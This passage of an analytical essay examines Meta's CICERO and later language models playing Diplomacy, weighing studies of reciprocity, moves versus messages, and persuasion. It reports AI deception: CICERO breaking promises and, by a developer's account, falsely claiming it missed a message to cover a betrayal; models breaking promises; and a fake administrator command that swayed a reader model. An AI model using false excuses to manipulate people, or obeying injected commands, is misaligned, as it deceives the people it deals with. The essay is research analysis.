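Goff meant this as praise, but if he is right, CICERO reciprocates neither help nor betrayal. A player who softens toward an old ally is often returning past help, and one who wants revenge is punishing a betrayal. His remark is hard to reconcile with "empathy" unless that means working out what other players want, which CICERO does to some extent through its forecasts.

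CICERO seems to have annoyed people in some settings but not others. Claes de Graaff, the league opponent who learned only later that he had faced a bot, accepted its betrayals as normal for a top player. Players in the later games were much less positive when asked whether they enjoyed talking with the AIs.

### One person against six copies

*Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (Zijlstra, 2022) shows an entire game in real time, with every message and commentary by Zijlstra, another co-author of the CICERO article. In online discussions of what is very probably this game, viewers describe him as the only human, with copies of CICERO playing the other six powers.

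Viewers noticed that the bots kept pursuing their own interests after a betrayal. One recalled the commentary contrasting this with human experts, who, when losing, often send all their forces against whoever betrayed them. Another thought the human had won by exploiting this difference. The game suggests that the weakness is real, but it was a single game played by someone who knew the system well, so it doesn't show how often ordinary players would find the weakness.

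Noam Brown, one of CICERO's lead researchers, replied that this was only a demonstration, and that the team had neither intended CICERO for that setting nor evaluated it there. They had designed it for anonymous games with a large pool of players, where people don't know which player is a bot or whether there is one. In those games, he wrote, CICERO gets "the benefit of a tit-for-tat reputation" without having to earn it. Mowshowitz had pointed out the same advantage.

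According to Brown, the planner explicitly relies on this anonymity. CICERO assumes that the other players expect its λ, the weight on human habits, to come from a range of values. It actually uses a single low value, so it relies less on human habits and more on calculation than they expect. Brown wrote that if everyone knew which player was the bot, CICERO should instead be set to assume that they expect the real value. It would then play a much more varied strategy that was harder to exploit.

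This would make CICERO less predictable without making it retaliate. An opponent who can't guess where CICERO's fleet will go may hesitate to attack this turn, but has no reason to fear retaliation next year.

The 24-game study also falls outside the setting that Brown described, but CICERO still won most of its games. Its other strengths more than made up for any disadvantage it had there from not holding grudges.

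### When retaliation pays

Suppose that Germany can gain $G$ by betraying England. Germany thinks there is a probability $p$ that England will retaliate, which would cost Germany $L$. Betrayal pays when

$$G > p \times L$$

If the betrayal would gain Germany two centers and retaliation would take away three, Germany should keep its word when $p$ is 0.8, because the expected loss is 2.4 centers. When $p$ is 0.2, the expected loss is only 0.6 centers, so Germany should attack.

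In an anonymous league, Germany bases its estimate of $p$ on its experience of people in general. If CICERO is England, revenge can't undo the betrayal, and it can't build CICERO a reputation for the next game because its opponents there won't know who it is. Revenge would mostly lower its score, so declining to take it is sound play. It is also a form of free riding, because human players maintain the threat of revenge by sometimes giving up points to punish a traitor, and CICERO benefits from that threat without contributing to it.

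The argument is weaker within a single game. A league game was long enough for Germany to betray England in 1903, see that England did not retaliate, and try again in 1905. The other players can also see on the board how England responds. So a limited response that left Germany nothing to gain from a second betrayal could help England even among strangers. Sacrificing a whole position for revenge is much harder to justify by points, and one viewer of the commentated game wrote that their own style was closer to the bots'. Testing a more vengeful version of CICERO in the same kind of league would show which approach scores better.

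Once people know which player is the bot, $p$ should fall toward the rate at which CICERO really retaliates, and its restraint becomes a weakness. Toby Walsh made a similar argument in The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, writing that honesty works surprisingly well in the game, but not if opponents know that you will never betray them. His reasoning applies equally to a player who is known never to take revenge, although his premise that CICERO is always honest doesn't fit its record of broken promises.

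Anonymity is a much weaker excuse for failing to return help, because returning a favor often takes little sacrifice and can make an ally more willing to offer support again in the same game. If CICERO had a social failing in the league, it was more likely a failure to return help than its lack of vengeance. CICERO ended up with fewer coordinated supports, as a player who neglected old allies probably would, but so would a player who often misread people's plans for the current turn. The totals can't distinguish between these two explanations.

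### What a direct test would need

None of these sources measures reciprocity. The order records measure coordination turn by turn, and the survey measures how people felt about planning and talking with the AIs. The claim that CICERO neither repaid help nor punished betrayal is an inference from its design, Goff's remark and the commentated game. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more often because they believed it held no grudges, but the survey included no statement about that belief.

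Orders from existing games would allow a first test of returned help. Researchers could calculate how much more likely CICERO is to support a player who supported it on the previous turn than one who did not:

$$R = P(\text{support}_{t+1} \mid \text{supported}_t) - P(\text{support}_{t+1} \mid \text{not supported}_t)$$

They could then compare the result with $R$ for human players. Even a completely selfish player would probably have an $R$ above zero, because two neighbors with a common enemy keep finding the same joint moves useful. The most informative turns would be those in which returning the help was slightly worse than another move, and CICERO's planner could help find them.

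Punishment would be harder to study this way because betrayals are rarer. The detection program found perhaps thirty promises to CICERO that people broke in the 24 games, after allowing for false alarms, and some of these breaches may not have harmed CICERO. An experiment could create more cases by having a trained player betray a neighbor at a fixed point in each game. The neighbor would be CICERO in half the games and a person in the other half. The researchers would then count how many units each victim sent after the traitor, and for how many turns.

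## What the moves and the messages each contribute

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games in which people knew that bots were present, even though people distrusted it and it took part in fewer joint moves than they did. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it "relies on strategy", and others now repeat this as settled. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, for example, attributes CICERO's success mainly to strategic superiority and adds that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

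There is good evidence that CICERO plays better moves than most people. It is much less clear whether it needs its messages, because the experiments that removed them all used bots as opponents.

### Twenty wins from 99 seats

CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats in those games, so some copy of it would often have won even if every player had been equally good. The expected number of wins would have been

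$$24 \times \frac{99}{168} \approx 14.1$$

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. If all players were equally strong, it would win that many or more in only about one in a hundred such studies, so CICERO was stronger. But the contest was closer than that total suggests. Per seat, CICERO won about 20% of the time and people at most 6%, compared with 14% if all players were equal.

It also finished with more supply centers on average, whichever power it played:

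| Power | People | CICERO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Austria and Turkey account for two-thirds of the total difference, and Italy for hardly any. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up when a power requires careful coordination of armies and fleets, as Italy does, and fall behind when it doesn't, as with Austria. This doesn't explain the difference for Turkey, since all three powers start with the same mix of units and Turkey needs its fleets at least as much as Italy does. The averages also come from few games, about ten for most of the human figures, so one early collapse could shift a figure noticeably.

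These results don't show how much the moves and the messages each contributed, because CICERO produced both. The other copies of CICERO in each game may also have contributed to the results, because players with the same planner may predict one another unusually well. The copies broke detected promises to each other in 0.57% of messages, slightly less often than they broke promises to people.

### CICERO against copies of itself

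To isolate the messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game they picked three powers at random to communicate and had the other four play without messages. The three talkers used one of these kinds of language, for 60 games each:

- full natural language, as in the games with people
- only those messages that the researchers' parser recognised as being about game actions
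- random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year but not to the position on the board

The researchers then fitted a regression to the final supply centers:

$$\text{centers} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{power}} + \beta_{\text{language}} + \varepsilon$$

Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of language, messages stripped down to talk about moves, added 0.2 centers over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Full conversation did no better than these stripped-down messages.

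The experiment can't show what tactics contribute to CICERO's performance, because all seven players had the same planner and so their tactics didn't vary. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the choice of language, and take this as support for their view that tactics drive CICERO's performance, but the power a player draws is a starting position rather than a tactic.

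Sensible messages had no large advantage over random ones in these games, but a moderate advantage remains possible. The average player ends with 34/7, or about 4.9, centers, and an advantage at the upper end of the interval would raise that by nearly a fifth.

The design also limited how much language could matter. With three talkers, only three of the 21 pairs of players could hold a conversation, whereas all 21 can in an ordinary game. The talkers were also addressing CICERO, which seldom acts on anyone's suggestions.

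The 0.2 also doesn't measure what a player gains by talking instead of staying silent, since it compares one kind of talk with another. A sample record in the paper shows how that gain could be measured from the data. In that game, France, Germany and Turkey could communicate and finished with 4, 10 and 9 centers, while the four silent powers shared the remaining 11. One game is not enough to draw a conclusion, but the same comparison over all 180 would be informative.

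Lee describes these experiments right after discussing the games with people and reports that limiting CICERO's communication did not significantly affect its high score. He concludes that negotiation plays little part in its talent. He doesn't mention that the opponents were also CICERO, so readers could easily assume they were human.

### CICERO against imitations of people

Meta's own simulations suggest a different conclusion. Bakhtin and colleagues had one version of an agent play against six copies of another. They usually ran 280 games for each pairing, with the lone agent playing each of the seven powers 40 times. An equal share of the points among seven players is 14.3%.

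In one set of games, the six opponents were "imitation agents", which do no planning and use a model of human play to choose both their moves and the intents behind their messages. In the other set, the six opponents were copies of CICERO.

| The lone player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
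| CICERO without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO, sending no messages | 13.7% | Not reported |
| CICERO, neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO, with position values learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | Not reported |

Most of these figures have a standard error of between one and two percentage points.

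When a lone player faced imitation agents, its moves and messages mattered about equally. CICERO scored 18.3 points lower without messages, losing more than half its score. Even with all its planning intact, it then did no better than an average player. Replacing that planning with imitation lowered the score by 17.7 points when the player could send messages and by 12.6 when it couldn't. Good moves were still worth a lot without messages, since a silent imitation agent scored almost nothing.

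The content of CICERO's messages hardly seemed to matter, though. Removing the intents and filters, which make its messages more sensible, raised its score slightly because it then sent more messages. Sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%. Even the imitation agent's score rose from 14.3% to 23.6% just from sending more messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the opponents. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to the messages themselves with friendly moves. In one position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability to England convoying its army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In the training games, people sent such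 thanks only when there was an agreement, so the model predicted England's move as if there were one.

A human playing England would have asked Russia what it was talking about. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to judge changes in dialogue.

The games against six CICEROs fit the claim about tactics better. Replacing the planner with imitation lowered CICERO's score by 9.8 points, while removing language lowered it by 3.8. The loss from removing language is still over a quarter of CICERO's score, and larger than Wongkamjan and colleagues' estimate would suggest. The studies are hard to compare directly because Meta's player without language could neither send nor receive messages while its six opponents could all talk to each other, and because Meta's scoring squares the number of centers, which magnifies small differences on the board.

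### Why neither kind of bot can stand in for people

One set of opponents gave messages far too much attention, and the other gave them rather little. People probably fall somewhere in between, but the simulations don't show where.

The 2022 league provides a rough check on the imitation agents. CICERO used its more talkative settings there and scored 25.8%, about half of what it scored with the same settings against the imitations. People were much harder to beat than the imitations, and presumably also much harder to win over with frequent messages.

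People also react to silence in ways that CICERO does not. In the 24-game study, one message between France and Germany, who are trying to agree on moves, reads "It's very hard to coordinate with silence." A person who gets no answer may look for another ally, and may still remember the snub in the next game year. Random messages would work even less well than silence on people, who would notice within a turn or two that the sender was talking about a different game.

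There is a little direct testimony on how CICERO's messages helped it against people. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior, CICERO co-author Markus Zijlstra recalls that when CICERO planned something a player would dislike, it often stopped writing to that player because the filters rejected honest drafts that would have revealed the plan. On the next turn, CICERO would often apologize, writing that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders.

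According to Zijlstra, this "worked surprisingly well" as long as CICERO didn't try it repeatedly on the same person. Players often took the move for an honest mistake and kept working with CICERO, which had meanwhile improved its position. The excuse was false, but human players often use it after a silence, and the language model probably learned it from their games.

His account doesn't quite match the published design, in which the filter for strategic value removes only the worst few drafts. Other filters, or the rules for when to write, probably contributed to the silences. The account is also a developer's recollection, with no count of how often the excuse worked. But it involves real people, and it describes CICERO making a profitable move and then using a message to avoid the consequences, which neither set of simulations could capture well.

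### Moves that work like messages

Moves can also influence people socially, so tactics and communication overlap more than they seem to. Dharna and colleagues include another of Zijlstra's stories, about the no-press agent Diplodocus. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus was playing Italy. Early in the game, it moved into one of his home centers, which players usually take as a declaration of war when they can't send messages. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his in place. These supports had no tactical purpose, and he read them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

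Diplodocus's orders had the same effect on an expert as an offer, even though it sent no messages. Nobody knows whether anything in its calculations corresponded to an offer. Crediting this success to "strategy, not communication" would miss much of what happened, because the orders also served as communication.

CICERO's planner itself contains social knowledge, because its model for valuing positions was trained on games with humanlike coordination. Bakhtin and colleagues compared this model with one trained on players who chose their moves independently. CICERO's model scored 55% and the other 47% against six opponents that coordinated, but 22% and 26% against opponents that didn't. Part of CICERO's apparent tactical strength therefore comes from knowledge of who tends to help whom, which it learned from the results of human negotiation.

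### Lending CICERO's engine to human players

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* describes an experiment that separated moves from messages in games with people. The researchers turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS, which predicted the orders and messages CICERO would produce in a player's position and showed them to the player as advice. It updated its suggestions each time the player sent a message.

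The study had 41 players across twelve games. Each game had two to five people and ten-minute turns. Some players were veterans from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, while others came from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy or learned the rules. On every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to receive move advice, message advice, both or neither.

| | Move advice offered | Accepted | Message advice offered | Accepted |
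|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Novices accepted move advice about five times as often as message advice. Veterans mostly ignored both.

To estimate how advice affected play, the researchers used a regression to predict how many centers a player gains or loses in a turn, controlling for the player's power and experience and how far the game had progressed. Turns without advice had a coefficient of about −0.05. Message advice alone also had a negative coefficient, while move advice alone had a slightly positive one and the two together had the most positive.

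Taken at face value, this pattern suggests that CICERO's messages are useful only when they accompany its moves. That would make sense, because a proposal helps most when a good plan is behind it. A player who gets only suggested messages also has more to read in a ten-minute turn and no better idea of which moves to order.

The effects are small, however. If the −0.05 applied to every turn of a fourteen-turn game, a player without advice would end up about 0.7 centers worse off. The study covered 1,070 player turns, or roughly 270 for each of the four settings. If a player's gain or loss typically varies by about one center from turn to turn, the average for each setting would have a standard error of around 0.06. That is larger than the 0.05 coefficient, so the order of the settings could easily be partly luck.

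Changing the advice every turn also biases the comparison against messages. A better move can win a center at once, but a friendly message may not help until two turns later, when the same player is receiving different advice or none. Giving each player one kind of advice for the whole game would capture these delayed effects but would require many more games.

The researchers report that novices did surprisingly well. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player lost all their units before the end, whereas three or four usually do. CICERO won eight of the twelve games. If each of the 41 players took one seat and CICERO filled the rest, it would have won about six at equal skill. Its lead was therefore less clear than in the earlier study, but twelve games are too few to show that the advice was the reason.

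### What a rejected message means

The acceptance rates don't show that people valued CICERO's moves and found its messages poor. A player has to give every unit an order each turn, so there is always a use for a suggested move, but sending messages is optional. A player who has already written to Turkey, or doesn't want to, will ignore even a good suggested message.

Players also took ideas from suggested messages without accepting them. PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" (A bounce is a standoff that keeps both units out of a region.) A novice playing Italy reworded a request for Turkey to move to Constantinople more politely. In survey responses, some players said that the suggestions were handy for quick, simple communication and that they regretted not using them more.

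It is hard to tell how common such borrowing was. The researchers used SMATCH, which measures overlap in meaning, to compare suggestions with the messages people sent. Many pairs scored high, but middling scores are weak evidence of whether a player took up the idea. One pair scored 0.55 even though PHOLUS suggested warning Turkey about a Russian attack and the player instead wrote about holding Marseilles. Another pair, in which both versions turned down a request for the same reason, scored 0.56.

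Sometimes players rejected a message because they had a better plan. In one game, Italy captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS proposed replies that feigned innocence. The player ignored them and asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city. This is fair evidence against the advice, since CICERO's engine suggested ways to explain the attack to an enemy when the player could get Turkey's help.

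The sender accepts or rejects a suggestion, but persuasion depends on the recipient. A message that the sender found bland might still have persuaded the player controlling Turkey.

PHOLUS's move advice also had social weaknesses. When a player wanted an alliance, it sometimes recommended moves that the intended ally would have seen as hostile. Players found the advice short-sighted in complicated positions where allies had to work together. Novices also followed it less as a turn went on. Their planned orders matched 80% of the recommended ones at the start of a turn but only about 70% by the end. Conversation with the other players probably explains much of that drop.

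### How far the claim about tactics holds

As a more direct test, Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to run five to ten more games with people in which CICERO could send only information about moves, to see whether it still won at the same rate. They do not seem to have published any results. Their later work used CICERO's engine as an adviser and, in *Should I Trust You?*, to estimate whether a proposal is deceptive.

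So few games could not have settled the matter anyway. If the restricted CICERO had won six out of ten, the 95% range for its true win rate would have run from 26% to 88%, which includes both the original rate and the rate for players of equal skill. Counting supply centers would be more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough. The interval in the 180-game study implies that final totals vary by about 3.4 centers from seat to seat, so detecting a difference of one center would take about 180 seats for each version of CICERO, or close to ninety games with four CICEROs in each. A silent version would also be a harder test, because a CICERO restricted to talking about moves would keep the most useful part of its language.

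Without such games, the best argument that CICERO succeeded through tactics is indirect. In the 24-game study, CICERO's messages gave it no visible advantage over people, who persuaded each other more often and trusted each other more, yet it finished with more centers. Its advantage must therefore have come mainly from its moves, perhaps with some help from the other copies of CICERO on the board. Meta's simulations also provide evidence that its planning is powerful, since an agent that only imitated people earned less than a third of an equal share against six CICEROs.

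That explains why CICERO beats people who can also talk, but it doesn't show that CICERO could beat them without talking. Its messages may have been ordinary and still necessary, because even a player with excellent moves needs neighbors who will at least leave it alone, and sometimes support it. Talking did help it coordinate supports in the league. Jonathan May told Lee that CICERO is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make", and the evidence supports this. But showing that negotiation plays little part in its success would require games between people and a version of CICERO that can't negotiate.

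## Negotiation style in human and later language-model play

Players were critical of how CICERO talked, which wins and changed orders don't measure. Wongkamjan and colleagues called its communication transactional, and few of their players enjoyed it. Such talk seems shallow, but a player can be shallow either by discussing only this turn's moves and never the partnership, or by expressing warmth and loyalty while proposing nothing that would work on the board. CICERO plans only the current turn and is more likely to neglect the partnership, while a general language model with no Diplomacy training is more likely to make polite proposals that make no sense.

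A program can count the friendly phrases and suggested moves in a message, but it is much harder to tell from the text alone whether the friendship will last or the moves make sense.

### Eight negotiating tactics

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, by Wenkai Li and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed attempt to measure negotiating style in the game. It covers eight tactics, and one message can contain several.

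| Tactic | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | A plan or request for a move by the sender or recipient | "please cut Marseilles" |
| Reasoning | A reason for a move | "It harms Austria, our mutual enemy" |
| Sharing information | News about a third player | "England has told me that he will support his army into Belgium" |
| Rapport | Building trust between the two players | "I'd much rather work with you" |
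| Compliment | Praise or a greeting | "You are my favorite" |
| Reassurance | Restoring the recipient's confidence | "I promise I'll never let you down" |
| Apology | Regret about a move | "Sorry I won't be able to cut off Gascony this turn" |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's own feelings or opinions | "So I'm in sort of a conflicted spot" |

To "cut" a unit is to attack it so that it can't give support. The first three examples are human messages from elsewhere in the paper that fit the definitions, and the last five come from the instructions for annotators.

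Li and colleagues wanted to label thousands of games, so they used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer a yes-or-no question about each tactic. To check its labels, three of them labelled 128 messages by hand. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.678, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Once the prompt included instructions and examples, Qwen3-8B's labels agreed with theirs moderately well, and better than those of the crowd workers whom earlier researchers had paid to do the job.

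The scale they used, Gwet's AC1, is generous to a judge of rare tactics. For two judges and a yes-or-no question it is

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $p_a$ is the share of messages on which the judges agree and $\pi$ is the average share that they mark "yes". Suppose that the experts find six apologies among the 128 messages, and the model answers "no" every time. They agree on 122 messages, and AC1 comes out at 0.95, although the model has not found a single apology. Li and colleagues chose AC1 because the usual alternative, Fleiss' kappa, can make good judges look bad when a label is rare. That is a real problem, but high agreement on apologies and compliments, which the paper reports, says little about whether the model can find them.

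The paper's table of examples marks one message as containing an apology, but the message only praises "our growing naval presence" and looks forward to working together.

### Which tactics go with success

The researchers ran this judge over 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy, the site whose games CICERO learned from, and compared each player's tactics with the supply centers that player gained. The table gives the simple correlations and the coefficients from a regression that controls for how much the player wrote.

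| Tactic | Correlation with centers gained | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive, but talkative players use more of everything. Once length is in the regression, only talk about moves and rapport keep a clearly positive coefficient. (The paper's text gives 0.51 for rapport, where its table has 0.41.)

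Li and colleagues sort the tactics by Aristotle's three modes of persuasion, and conclude that appeals to credibility and reason work best and that players are skeptical of appeals to emotion. Their figures contradict this. Reasoning is the only tactic they class as an appeal to reason, and its coefficient is negative. Rapport, which they class as an appeal to emotion, does better than every other tactic except talk about moves.

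Even the rapport result doesn't show that friendliness wins centers, because a player who is about to take a center with an ally's help has a move to discuss and good reason to be pleasant. The effects are also modest. The strongest correlation explains about 6% of the variation in gains, and models given all the tactics predicted short-term success correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

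The comparison between winners and losers is more persuasive because it matches players by number of centers. Among players with five centers, eventual winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers about 12.5. The paper's claim that winners negotiate more at every stage goes too far, since losers were slightly ahead at three centers and the differences at nine or more did not pass the paper's main test. But the gap is large in the middle of the game. Winners may have had more allies left to write to, though the gap is also what one would expect if conversation helps.

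### How models differed from people

Li and colleagues compared human players with three general models, not with CICERO. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it trained for step-by-step reasoning, and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral. Each model took a player's place at 1,000 points in past games and wrote one reply to the partner's last message. The researchers then averaged how often each tactic appeared per sentence and measured how far each model's averages were from the human ones.

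Magistral negotiated most like people, and the reasoning version of Llama least like them. All three models shared fewer personal thoughts and offered less reassurance than people did. In the printed examples, one human writes, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you". Another asks an ally for help, admits that the plan benefits only the asker this turn, and invites the ally to do something else if there is a better option. The models seldom tease, hedge or concede anything, and instead write that both sides should continue to work together.

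The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns that went well for the sender. This brought the models' mix of tactics slightly closer to the human one. One measure of distance improved by 2.2% for the reasoning model and 0.7% for Magistral. The models still had difficulty with reassurance and personal thoughts. The researchers did not test whether the retrained models played better.

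There is reason to doubt that using more negotiation tactics means negotiating better. The paper praises the retrained reasoning model for making concrete plans and commitments. In one of its examples, the model agrees to an ally's proposal and writes, "I will move my army from Belgium to Moscow", and also plans to send the fleet in Kiel to St. Petersburg. No unit can make either move in one turn. By a count of tactics, the message looks like an improvement because it names units and destinations and promises cooperation, but any human ally would see at once that the moves are impossible.

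CICERO, with its planner, probably has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Running the same judge over CICERO's published league messages would test whether it wrote less to build rapport than its opponents did. The comparison would have to be with people in those same games, because people with five minutes to negotiate with six other players probably sound transactional too. Turns in ordinary online games can last one to three days, and one player in the webDiplomacy sample promises to check for messages "before tomorrow night".

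### General models at the full game

Later language models can play full-press Diplomacy without special training, given enough help with the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes a system that turns the map into text, lists each unit's legal moves, and lets the model keep a private diary and rate every rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. In the main test, the model being tested played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each tested model played 20 games, with higher scores for surviving, holding supply centers and winning early.

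OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. The other players rated o3 much more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had grown large. To test whether this goodwill held o3 back by making it less likely to attack friendly players, the researchers repeated the test without messages. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with messages.

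It is an attractive idea, and would make o3 almost the opposite of CICERO, which gives its earlier promises very little weight. But a clear lead in one test and an unclear lead in the other don't add up to a clear change. Working back from the p-values, the standard errors of the two leads are about 1.3 and 2.4 points. The change between them is therefore

$$3.1 - 0.65 = 2.45, \qquad \text{with a standard error of } \sqrt{1.3^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 2.7$$

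which is well within what chance would produce. The two leads also don't reveal whether o3 did better in silence or Kimi-K2 did worse.

The models could write forcefully. In one game, Kimi-K2 as France ordered Italy to pull back its armies or face "war with a French boot on your throat". Italy complied, and France invaded anyway. In another, o3 as Russia promised a nearly beaten Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, an honorable exit and no trouble in future games if it disbanded its last fleet. Few human players would give up their last unit for that, but Turkey agreed and also shared intelligence about Italy.

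In another experiment, GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages of four models and judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 about 51%. These rates are shares of promises, so they can't be compared with CICERO's rate of broken commitments, which is a share of all messages. They also include promises broken through incompetence as well as dishonesty. Promises of support were among those the models broke most, at 66% to 76%, and weaker models often get support orders wrong. The reliability check compared GPT-4o with itself at different settings, so it could not detect mistakes that the model makes consistently.

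To test persuasion, the researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method. The readers of its messages were all copies of Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. An attempt counted as a success if the reader gave Turkey a better label, even if the reader's orders stayed the same. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the reader to answer "Yes, my liege" shifted the labels more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary method. The results show how gullible one small model was, but a human player would presumably not have obeyed the command.

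### Does negotiation spoil planning?

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and social tests for language models, also compared Diplomacy with and without messages. The results below come from four-agent games, except for the last two columns, which show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the models' messages in separate six-agent games.

| Model | Centers without negotiation | Centers with negotiation | Peaceful messages per hostile one | Proposals accepted |
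|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 9.3 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 2.0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 3.2 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 0.95 | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 2.8 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 41% |

With conversation, the share of o1's moves that succeeded rose from 70% to 85%, and for attacks the share rose from 44% to 83%. This counts against the suggestion by Yao and colleagues that intense conversation disrupted the reasoning of o1, otherwise the strongest planner, since disrupted reasoning should have made more of its orders fail. It did give fewer orders, because it had fewer units. Perhaps o1 made peace with neighbors it could have beaten, since its messages were by far the most peaceful and the other players accepted most of its proposals. But GPT-4o does not fit this explanation, because it was more peaceful than o1-preview and gained centers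 by talking. Opponents may also have used their messages to ally against the leader. The totals are whole numbers with no error ranges, so each may rest on very few games, and luck could explain much of the difference between them.

Two of the message measures are better indicators of depth than a count of compliments. One records whether a message considers the other player's point of view, and the other records whether it makes a conditional offer ("I will if you will"). DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 for conditional offers, while GPT-4o scored 0.04. A player would begin a relationship of mutual favors with a conditional offer, but the score doesn't measure whether the favor is ever done.

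Yao and colleagues write that most models lack the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. They may be right, but their human data came from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In both studies' Diplomacy games, models played each other and models judged the messages, so no person had to decide whether to trust a model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well negotiate better.

### Persuasion away from the board

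Current language models have become very persuasive outside Diplomacy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main task, a person rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models shifted ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. Their advantage was 5.6 points over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

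In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Compared with this, CICERO's 10.9% success rate at persuading people, about half the human rate, looks weak. CICERO's language model is small and old, and a current one would surely write better messages. It is unclear whether better messages would persuade Diplomacy players.

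The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, its lead over champion debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. Diplomacy leaves little room for replies that long. People in the 24 games with CICERO received nearly ten messages per ten-minute turn, and at 294 words each they would have had about 2,800 words to read before entering orders. There are also fewer facts to supply, because both players can see the board.

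The larger difference is that a rival has a motive to deceive. A person discussing immigration policy loses nothing if the other side is insincere, since an argument can be good whoever makes it. An offer of support is worth only as much as the intention behind it. Let $p$ be Germany's belief, before any message, that England will keep its word. After an offer $m$, the belief should be

$$P(\text{keep} \mid m) = \frac{p\,P(m \mid \text{keep})}{p\,P(m \mid \text{keep}) + (1-p)\,P(m \mid \text{betray})}$$

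If England would write the same offer whether or not it planned to betray Germany, the two probabilities of $m$ are equal and Germany's belief stays at $p$, however well England writes. The offer raises Germany's belief only if England would be less likely to send it when planning betrayal. If it would be half as likely, a belief of 0.6 rises to 0.75. Rivals of a model that can write warm and convincing offers at will therefore have good reason to treat such offers as uninformative.

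Real players are less strict than the formula, and people do respond to charm. They are also poor at spotting falsehood. In the policy conversations, how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Similarly, the messages that players marked as lies in the CICERO games hardly matched the lies that senders admitted. But a Diplomacy player finds out within minutes whether a neighbor gave the promised support, and meets the same neighbor again next turn. Participants in the debate and donation studies had no such check, and the effects faded. After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months, the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

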